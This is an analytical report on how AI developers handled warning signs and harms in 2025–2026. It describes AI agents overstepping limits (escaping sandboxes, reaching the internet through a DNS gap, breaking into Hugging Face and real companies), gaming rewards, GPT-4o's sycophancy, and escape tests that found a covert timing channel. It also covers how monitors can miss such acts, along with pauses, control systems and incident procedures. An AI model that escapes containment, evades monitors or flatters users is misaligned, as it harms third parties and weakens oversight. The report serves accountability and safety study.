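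The model was in limited, monitored use by staff when it escaped, so people were watching for problems and could clearly respond by withdrawing access. The agents in ExploitGym were running in a test where OpenAI had not switched on the monitoring of model reasoning that it already used for many training runs and most internal coding. The GitHub post was also public and hard to dismiss as part of the exercise. But OpenAI chose to publish this case as an example of good practice, and similar cases it handled badly may never have become public.

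### The September pause

On 20 September an agent again got around OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run. Its task was to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. It tested the connection by asking about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions.

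| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | The open internet, including other people's Hugging Face accounts | Short questions to a public chatbot |
| Contact between agents | A shared message board | None reported |
| Who or what noticed | An internal team | An automated monitor, then a human reviewer |
| First response | None recorded | Staff stopped the run by hand |
| Wider response | Training and testing continued | OpenAI paused work on its most capable models until 1 October |

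The agent did less in September than agents had done in May, but OpenAI responded much more strongly. The company halted all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and retested its defences. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

The first few hours went less well. The run failed to stop automatically, which left people unsure whether it was supposed to stop. Staff ended it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the limit OpenAI had announced the month before.

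The response may have been larger because the July breach made OpenAI willing to act on less serious incidents. Or OpenAI's models may have become dangerous enough that even a small escape justified a pause. OpenAI gives both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for its new safeguards, and the two came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

The range of models covered by the new rules is some evidence for the first explanation. OpenAI now requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had run it in ExploitGym without that monitoring. The rules are stricter even for models no more capable than those of July, so growing capability can't be the whole reason for the change. OpenAI may have tightened its rules mainly because it learned from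 the breach what its existing models could do.

OpenAI's stated reason for the September pause also suggests a change in procedure. Its safety case, a written argument that a training run is safe, depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. Once an agent had reached a chatbot, the first condition had failed, so staff did not have to argue about how much harm a question about France could do. In May, they apparently had no such document to compare the agents' behaviour with.

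The breadth of the pause may have had more to do with the models' abilities, since OpenAI stopped work only on its most capable ones. Publicity could also have contributed, because a second undisclosed escape would have been very damaging after July.

### Why a near miss may not alarm anyone

The June alert and the July outage were near misses as far as the responders knew. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied how people react to such events by asking NASA staff, contractors and students to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners on an uncrewed spacecraft. Some participants read that the mission had succeeded, some that luck had saved it from a design flaw, and others that the same flaw had destroyed it.

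Participants rated a manager who made the same decisions in every version of a spacecraft mission. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission succeeded by luck as when it went smoothly, and lower when the spacecraft was lost. In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who knew that earlier storms had done no damage were more willing to drive on.

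A near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) ran experiments about hurricanes and oil drilling for *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. People took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened, but took more risks when they saw it as one that had not happened.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July fits the first pattern. The outage had been inconvenient, responders had fixed its apparent cause, and nobody outside the company was known to have suffered. Describing the incident in a summary as "agents took over a shared server and could have reached the internet" might have delayed the restart longer than describing it as "agents caused an outage".

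The experiments explain only part of what happened at OpenAI, because Dillon and Tinsley told their participants how close the mission had come to failure. OpenAI's leaders did not have comparable information in July. They did not know about the message board, so they could hardly have drawn the right lesson from it.

### Who owns a warning and who can stop the work

OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incident. A security specialist could see a compromised server and repair it, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what people intend, could see that the models had learned to cheat. OpenAI later found that some of its training had rewarded this kind of cheating, so repairing the server left part of the cause in place.

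A written procedure evidently wasn't enough. On 28 May, two days after agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on sorting incidents and on who is responsible for risk. The framework covers European legal requirements, and the people who saw the agents' messages may not have thought of them as the kind of incident it described.

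Companies disagree about whether one central team should be responsible for such risks. After the breach, OpenAI reportedly divided its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* presents the argument that warnings can be filed and forgotten in a central team, while specialists who sit with the engineers are closer to the models. But after such a split, nobody may be responsible for a warning that spans several subjects. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reports the company's denial and says that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

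Ownership also has to include the authority to stop the work. OpenAI describes the June decision as advice from on-call staff, so it is unclear who would have decided if those staff had wanted to stop the test. The dated alerts (27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September) all came on a Saturday or Sunday. This may be a coincidence, but a rule that depends on a senior person being available is weakest at weekends, when a small on-call group has to decide whether to interrupt expensive work.

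A risk threshold set in advance leads to a pause only if someone has the job of deciding that a model has reached it. Safety experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) argued that the models may already have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development.

OpenAI now plans to name the people who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Naming who approves a restart would have mattered most in July. Whoever approves one should have to ask other teams whether they have seen the same behaviour, because the team that made the repair may know only its own part of the problem.

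### Launches and the position of safety staff

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the problem is wider than one company. It draws on interviews with 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organisations. These practitioners said that companies often acted in response to pressure from the press, customers or regulators, and that incentives did not reward staff for preventing harm.

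*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with technology workers responsible for AI ethics. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. The companies measured success in numbers, and ethical problems were hard to count. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships through which staff passed on what they knew. People who raised problems therefore took a personal risk.

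Engineers outside these specialist roles reported similar limits. In *It's About Power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Insecure jobs and company incentives often kept them from resolving those concerns, even when they were fairly senior. All three studies depend on what people chose to tell researchers, and people who felt blocked may have been more willing to take part, so the studies can't show how often companies ignore warnings.

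There is little direct evidence that a launch deadline affected OpenAI's decisions in June and July. The research model was not a product, and ExploitGym was meant to find out how dangerous the models were. Pressure to finish a large test could have had the same effect, but nobody has documented it. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it proved more deceptive than the previous version in internal tests, so by then researchers' concerns could prevent a launch.

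A dispute soon afterwards raised doubts about how safe it was to voice such concerns. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had worked on the investigation into the breach. OpenAI said all three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking about safety or working with outside researchers.

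Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR without giving details or putting anything in writing. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI told reporters the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

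Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the evidence. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because an employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an outside investigator are safe and may avoid them all.

### Written records and lawsuits

A warning is easier to pass between teams if someone writes it down. But fear of liability, which may keep a developer from answering outsiders, could also lead its staff to describe a problem vaguely or discuss it only by phone.

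The best evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. Companies that suffer a breach often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators, because this can keep the findings out of a later lawsuit. The lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited which of the company's staff could read the conclusions, so the people responsible for preventing another breach might not learn what had caused the first.

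OpenAI followed part of this pattern. Outside lawyers took part in its response, and it says its technical experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were hired to assist those lawyers. But any fear of lawsuits did not stop it from publishing a 37-page technical report or letting METR and Redwood Research publish 91 pages (page counts from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

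OpenAI's two accounts, released on the same day, differ in one small way. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. In the blog post, it writes that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault. Lawyers might have preferred the first wording, but the difference could also have come from two people drafting in a hurry.

Keeping no record also has risks. If the team in May had logged its observation somewhere the July responders would look, the responders would have had a reason to delay the restart. It is unknown whether the team wrote anything down, or whether anyone worried about how a record would look in court. A company could reduce the conflict between keeping records and limiting legal exposure by recording facts promptly (what an agent did, when, and who was told) and leaving questions of blame to a later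 review.

### Later rules and outside reactions

In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI continued to change its procedures in the autumn. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

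OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room to fix the kind of failure it had in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. If staff or the automated monitor halt a job, Control Room refuses the next request and the model stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request until it is working again. This solves the mechanical part of the problem, but the 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene, and in September uncertainty about whether to intervene was part of the delay.

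OpenAI tests the new barriers by having its own models attack them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that these models escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them and found a way to communicate by timing how quickly a processor loaded data. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and added checks for hidden collaboration. It is much better to find such flaws in a planned exercise than through another company's breach, but finding them suggests that more remain.

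Outside researchers warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought OpenAI's plan for safety cases would be a great improvement if the company fully carried it out, but was not sure it would be enough.

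According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have outsiders lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Under its proposal, investigators could run the models involved and examine their training data. To investigate a lost warning, they would also need to see internal messages and alert logs and interview the people who were on call.

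## How developers respond after real harm

OpenAI rewrote its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although its staff had seen warning signs for weeks. Harm can prompt a response like this by revealing something the developer didn't know, such as that a fault exists or how many people it affects. It can also make a known problem harder to ignore, because customers complain, families sue or regulators threaten a ban.

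Developers may act after harm because they have learned something new or because they are under outside pressure. If they mainly lack information, a better report could get a fix before anyone suffers. If they mainly respond to pressure, even an excellent report may achieve nothing until someone outside the company applies it. Comparing what a developer knew before the harm with what it learned afterwards gives some indication of which explanation fits, as does checking whether it had already started on the changes it later announced.

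### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

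Some staff had been uneasy beforehand, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had tested several candidate versions on small groups of users. People preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and its praise was excessive.

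OpenAI's account differs in saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, though it acknowledges that some expert testers found the model "slightly off". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The testers therefore had only an impression to weigh against favourable quantitative results. OpenAI relied on those results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

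Users complained immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Engineers traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had favoured agreeable answers.

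After an outcry over a sycophantic update, OpenAI restored the previous version, which had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but the company reversed only one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose the earlier update's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

On 2 May OpenAI announced that it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if it could measure them only roughly and user tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let some users volunteer for earlier trials. Staff had already begun work on sycophancy tests, so the episode sped those up. The commitment to let testers' judgement block a release seems to have been new.

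OpenAI had released the update because a small group of users liked it, and the complaints gave it new evidence that the wider public did not. At the same time, embarrassment gave the company another reason to withdraw the update. Acting quickly was also easy because the previous version was ready to go back into service.

After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who missed GPT-4o's warmth objected, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It gave as reasons that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to The Decoder, Altman had acknowledged that the model "was causing some users harm", but the company did not give this as a reason.

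### Young users and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family, and near the end it gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against the company.

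According to Fortune (2025), Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in a court filing that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it.

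A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous advice later. OpenAI described this kind of fault in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the parents sued. It wrote that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. It also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. The parents instead allege that the systems recognised the danger and the conversation continued anyway. If so, the systems failed to act on a warning, and better detection alone would not fix that.

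OpenAI had known for years that vulnerable people might come to rely on a chatbot. In 2020, five years before Raine's death, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff were then debating whether the companion app Replika should use OpenAI's models, and the two companies eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

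In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although that alone doesn't prove ChatGPT caused them. In March 2025 Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate.

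OpenAI didn't know how common such problems were, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. Staff analysed a sample of conversations for signs of mental illness only after releasing GPT-5. They estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The method didn't obviously depend on a lawsuit or a death, so OpenAI could probably have made a similar estimate earlier.

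| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Break reminders; GPT-5 becomes the default model | Before the Raine lawsuit |
| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls | Raine's parents sue the same day |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls launch | 34 days after the lawsuit |
| May 2026 | Updates to recognise risk that builds up over time | Private lawsuits continue |
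| July 2026 | Alerts to parents when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence | Florida sued in June; other states were investigating |
| 18 August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens begins its release | Two months before eight more states sue |

The parental controls let families limit how ChatGPT responds to a teenager, turn off features such as memory and receive a notice if the system detects acute distress. A parent and teenager must first link their accounts. Reuters' *OpenAI launches parental controls in ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the controls start only if the person invited accepts, so a teenager can decline.

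A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that this work was already under way and that it would launch the controls within a month. It is believable that the work had already begun, because 34 days would be fast for building a working feature from nothing, and OpenAI had admitted in early August that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But the lawsuit probably made the controls a higher priority, since OpenAI set a public deadline only afterward.

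OpenAI also had warning of the legal risk. Another family had sued the chatbot company Character.AI the previous autumn. By the time Raine's parents sued, the judge in that case had allowed most of the claims to proceed and had rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. OpenAI may have begun building parental controls partly because of that case, although it hasn't said so.

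The lawsuits gave OpenAI a reason to make ChatGPT safer, but competition put pressure on the company to keep it warm and engaging. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Customers can now choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

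The state cases came later. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints because the states had coordinated and used the same lawyers, so the complaints are not independent pieces of evidence. The states mainly allege that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

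Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*, citing the Associated Press, notes that many of the allegations may concern events before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August. The states reply that extra safeguards don't prove the product is safe enough. OpenAI points to its protections for young users and says it will keep improving them. The states want courts to impose penalties and order changes to how ChatGPT deals with young people, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). No court had found the allegations true when the states sued. Families' separate lawsuits were still before a San Francisco court at the start of December, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports.

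OpenAI learned little from Raine's death about whether its chatbot could harm a vulnerable person, because an employee had demonstrated in 2020 that it could. It did learn how badly the safeguards could fail over weeks of conversation. The case also brought a named victim, a lawsuit and national attention to a problem that staff had until then described mostly in memos and studies. This legal and public pressure seems to explain the timing of the parental controls better than new information does, though some of the changes to the model itself came before the lawsuit.

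### The account review before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged violent content. The Wall Street Journal reported later in February that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some had wanted to alert the police. The company had decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone. OpenAI confirmed the review and said it had contacted the police after the shooting.

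In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI published the rule it was using. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban them. OpenAI wrote that if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". Because the threat had to be imminent, the rule did not cover a user who wrote about violence at length without a date or a target.

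The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account after the police released the attacker's name. In the state lawsuits of October 2026, officials allege that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), a tabloid account of those suits, reports that investigators found eight months of conversations and that the attacker allegedly used the chatbot until the day of the shooting. OpenAI has confirmed the ban and its decision not to call the police, but the claims about what the conversations contained are allegations.

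Canada's government summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa. On 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, the company told ministers it had made its criteria for informing the police more flexible. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said it would refer the same account if it discovered it under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It isn't clear how much the criteria had changed before the shooting.

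OpenAI's staff had read the user's conversations eight months before the shooting, so what they learned from it was what the user went on to do. That is relevant to where OpenAI should set its threshold for referring users to the police, but one missed attacker doesn't by itself prove that the threshold was wrong. Suppose that one in a thousand users who write this way later attacks someone. Referring them all would send the police to 999 people who weren't going to hurt anybody for each one who was, and some of the 999 would be in a mental health crisis. To choose a threshold well, OpenAI would need to know how many similar accounts it had banned and what became of their owners.

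The political damage from a second missed case was much clearer. OpenAI could defend its original decision as protecting users' privacy, but few people would accept that defence after another shooting. The speed of the change fits this explanation, since 16 days is a short time to study how well a threshold works.

Later changes went beyond police referrals. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes rules that OpenAI announced on 30 October, 16 days after the eight states sued. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even when a question looks harmless. Users of all ages will get less detail about past mass attacks. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs of a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations.

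OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Without a comparable figure from before the shooting, that total doesn't show how much the company's practice has changed. OpenAI has promised a report in early 2027 on preventing violence.

### Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), to undress people in photographs. X had just made it easier to edit any posted picture with Grok, which put the altered images in public replies. Most of the targets were women who had not consented, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December.

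xAI had received public warnings about this kind of image. In August 2025 The Verge reported that Grok's video tool had made topless footage of the singer Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. Consumer groups then asked US regulators to investigate. The reporter's test was a working demonstration on a real person's likeness, and it came more than four months before the surge on X.

On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation and editing through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app and website to do both. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they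 are illegal.

Regulators acted between the two steps. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced another on 14 January. The European Commission opened its own later that month. By June, Fortune (2026) was reporting European investigations of Grok over antisemitic content as well as sexualised images.

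Musk placed the responsibility on users and said anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January he said he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors. That statement was narrower than the complaint, because many of the images showed people, including children, in underwear or tiny swimsuits.

The December surge provided some new information about scale, since a tool that makes one topless video in a reporter's test is a smaller problem than one that millions of people use on strangers. But the images appeared publicly on the company's own platform, so it could see the scale without waiting for a regulator. Its first restriction still let paying users make such images. The company extended the restriction to everyone on X only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened a case.

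The sequence could be innocent, because limiting a feature to subscribers takes little engineering, while stopping a particular kind of edit takes longer to build and test. xAI may have planned both steps from the start, though it gave no public sign of this on 9 January. But xAI had kept the capability available after the warnings in August, which is stronger evidence that cost mattered than the sequence is.

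### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Two days later, though nobody had complained to it, Anthropic started checking whether Claude had ever reached the internet from cybersecurity tests that should have been sealed off. It found suspicious records that day and stopped all its cyber tests. By 24 July it had identified three intrusions into real organisations among 141,006 test runs. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

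In each test, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the settings. When Claude could not reach the fictional target, it sometimes found a real target instead.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it treated signs that they were real |
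|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into its database | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems ran, then used credentials from one of them | Argued that it must be in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

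The two organisations Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything, so the harm had put no pressure on the company. The evidence was in Anthropic's own records, but it had reviewed only samples of test transcripts, usually after the tests had finished.

In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in early September and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The wider search found the same four intrusions and no others of similar severity.

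Using Claude as the reviewer carries some risk. In a separate test, Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. The wider search did find all four known cases again.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had been given false information and seemed to believe it. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a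 biased way and acted recklessly, though it still found no sign that they had goals beyond the task.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused outside testers' cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. The company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal such a pause. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, but some training environments remained closed until staff could review them.

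During the pause Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now follow these practices:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and check the settings before each one.
- Ask the model to try to escape first, under close supervision, to find weak points.
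- Confirm that the task has a solution, because models often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- State which systems the model may attack, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that might be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and stop it if it goes out of bounds.

These changes respond closely to the faults Anthropic had found. They also followed a second incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own test. This time the testers had given it internet access deliberately, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented the incident. The requirement to set explicit limits is relevant to both cases.

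Some of the work Anthropic described predated the July disclosures. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and began a company-wide security effort, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the engineers' move as part of the August response, but Anthropic dates it to before the disclosures. Anthropic says the earlier effort missed tests, especially those built by outside companies.

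OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a specific thing to look for. It also made not looking riskier, since journalists and officials would soon ask whether other developers had the same problem. The consequences of inaction alone explain Anthropic's search less well than they explain the Grok restrictions. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the victims it reached had not detected, which brought it criticism it might otherwise have avoided, although someone else might have discovered them later if it had stayed silent.

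Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, then pressed Anthropic directly. He sent questions on 10 August and called the company's answers insufficient on 2 September. Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the answers suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. Anthropic's records support this criticism, since the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. Casar also asked whether the company could confirm that there had been only three incidents, and a fourth was soon disclosed.

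By early September Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are broader than those OpenAI set for METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic had said in July that it was discussing a review with METR, so the plan came before Casar's questions.

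### The length of each response

How quickly a developer seems to have acted depends on which event the count starts from. Parental controls arrived 34 days after Raine's parents sued, but more than five months after he died. Anthropic stopped its tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but about six months after Claude's first known intrusion. The table counts from the event that brought the problem to public attention or, in Anthropic's case, from the disclosure that prompted its search. This gives developers the benefit of the doubt about how much they knew earlier.

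| Case | What the developer had beforehand | What changed, and after how many days | Who was pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Testers' unease; favourable user tests | Withdrawal began after 4 days; new release rules after 8 | Users |
| Raine lawsuit | A staff member's tests from 2020; a study of heavy users | Parental controls after 34 days | Raine's parents; later, US states |
| Tumbler Ridge | A staff review and a ban | Looser criteria for informing police, announced after 16 days | Canada's government and the press |
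| Grok images | Public reports from August 2025 | Limit to paying users after 11 days; limits for all users after 16 | Regulators in several countries |
| Anthropic's intrusions | Unread evidence in its own records | Tests stopped after 2 days; new rules announced after 41 | Nobody directly at first; later, a member of Congress |

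## When developers act before harm occurs

OpenAI and xAI changed their products soon after harm became public. But between May 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot each restricted, slowed or weakened a model before there was any known harm from it. It is hard to tell how much the evidence alone influenced these decisions, because some came within weeks of an embarrassing incident and looking careful can be good for business.

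### Capability thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI had both written down in advance which abilities would require more protection. Such a capability threshold starts with an abstract argument, for instance that a model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon could get many people killed. Staff turn the argument into a description of the ability, choose tests for it and specify the safeguards the company will add if a model has it. When a model is nearly ready for release, they only need to check whether it has reached the threshold, and don't have to persuade colleagues who want to launch soon that the risk deserves attention.

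Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company must add the safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if staff have not yet determined that the model is far enough below it, as when tests are inconclusive.

It is difficult to decide how dangerous a model's abilities must be before developers should pause. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers stop training and releasing a model whenever it fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities. Other developers would pause similar work, so that the company that found the danger would not fall behind by stopping alone. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities, but it leaves open what "sufficiently" should mean. A low threshold would stop valuable work too often, and a high one could let a dangerous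 model through.

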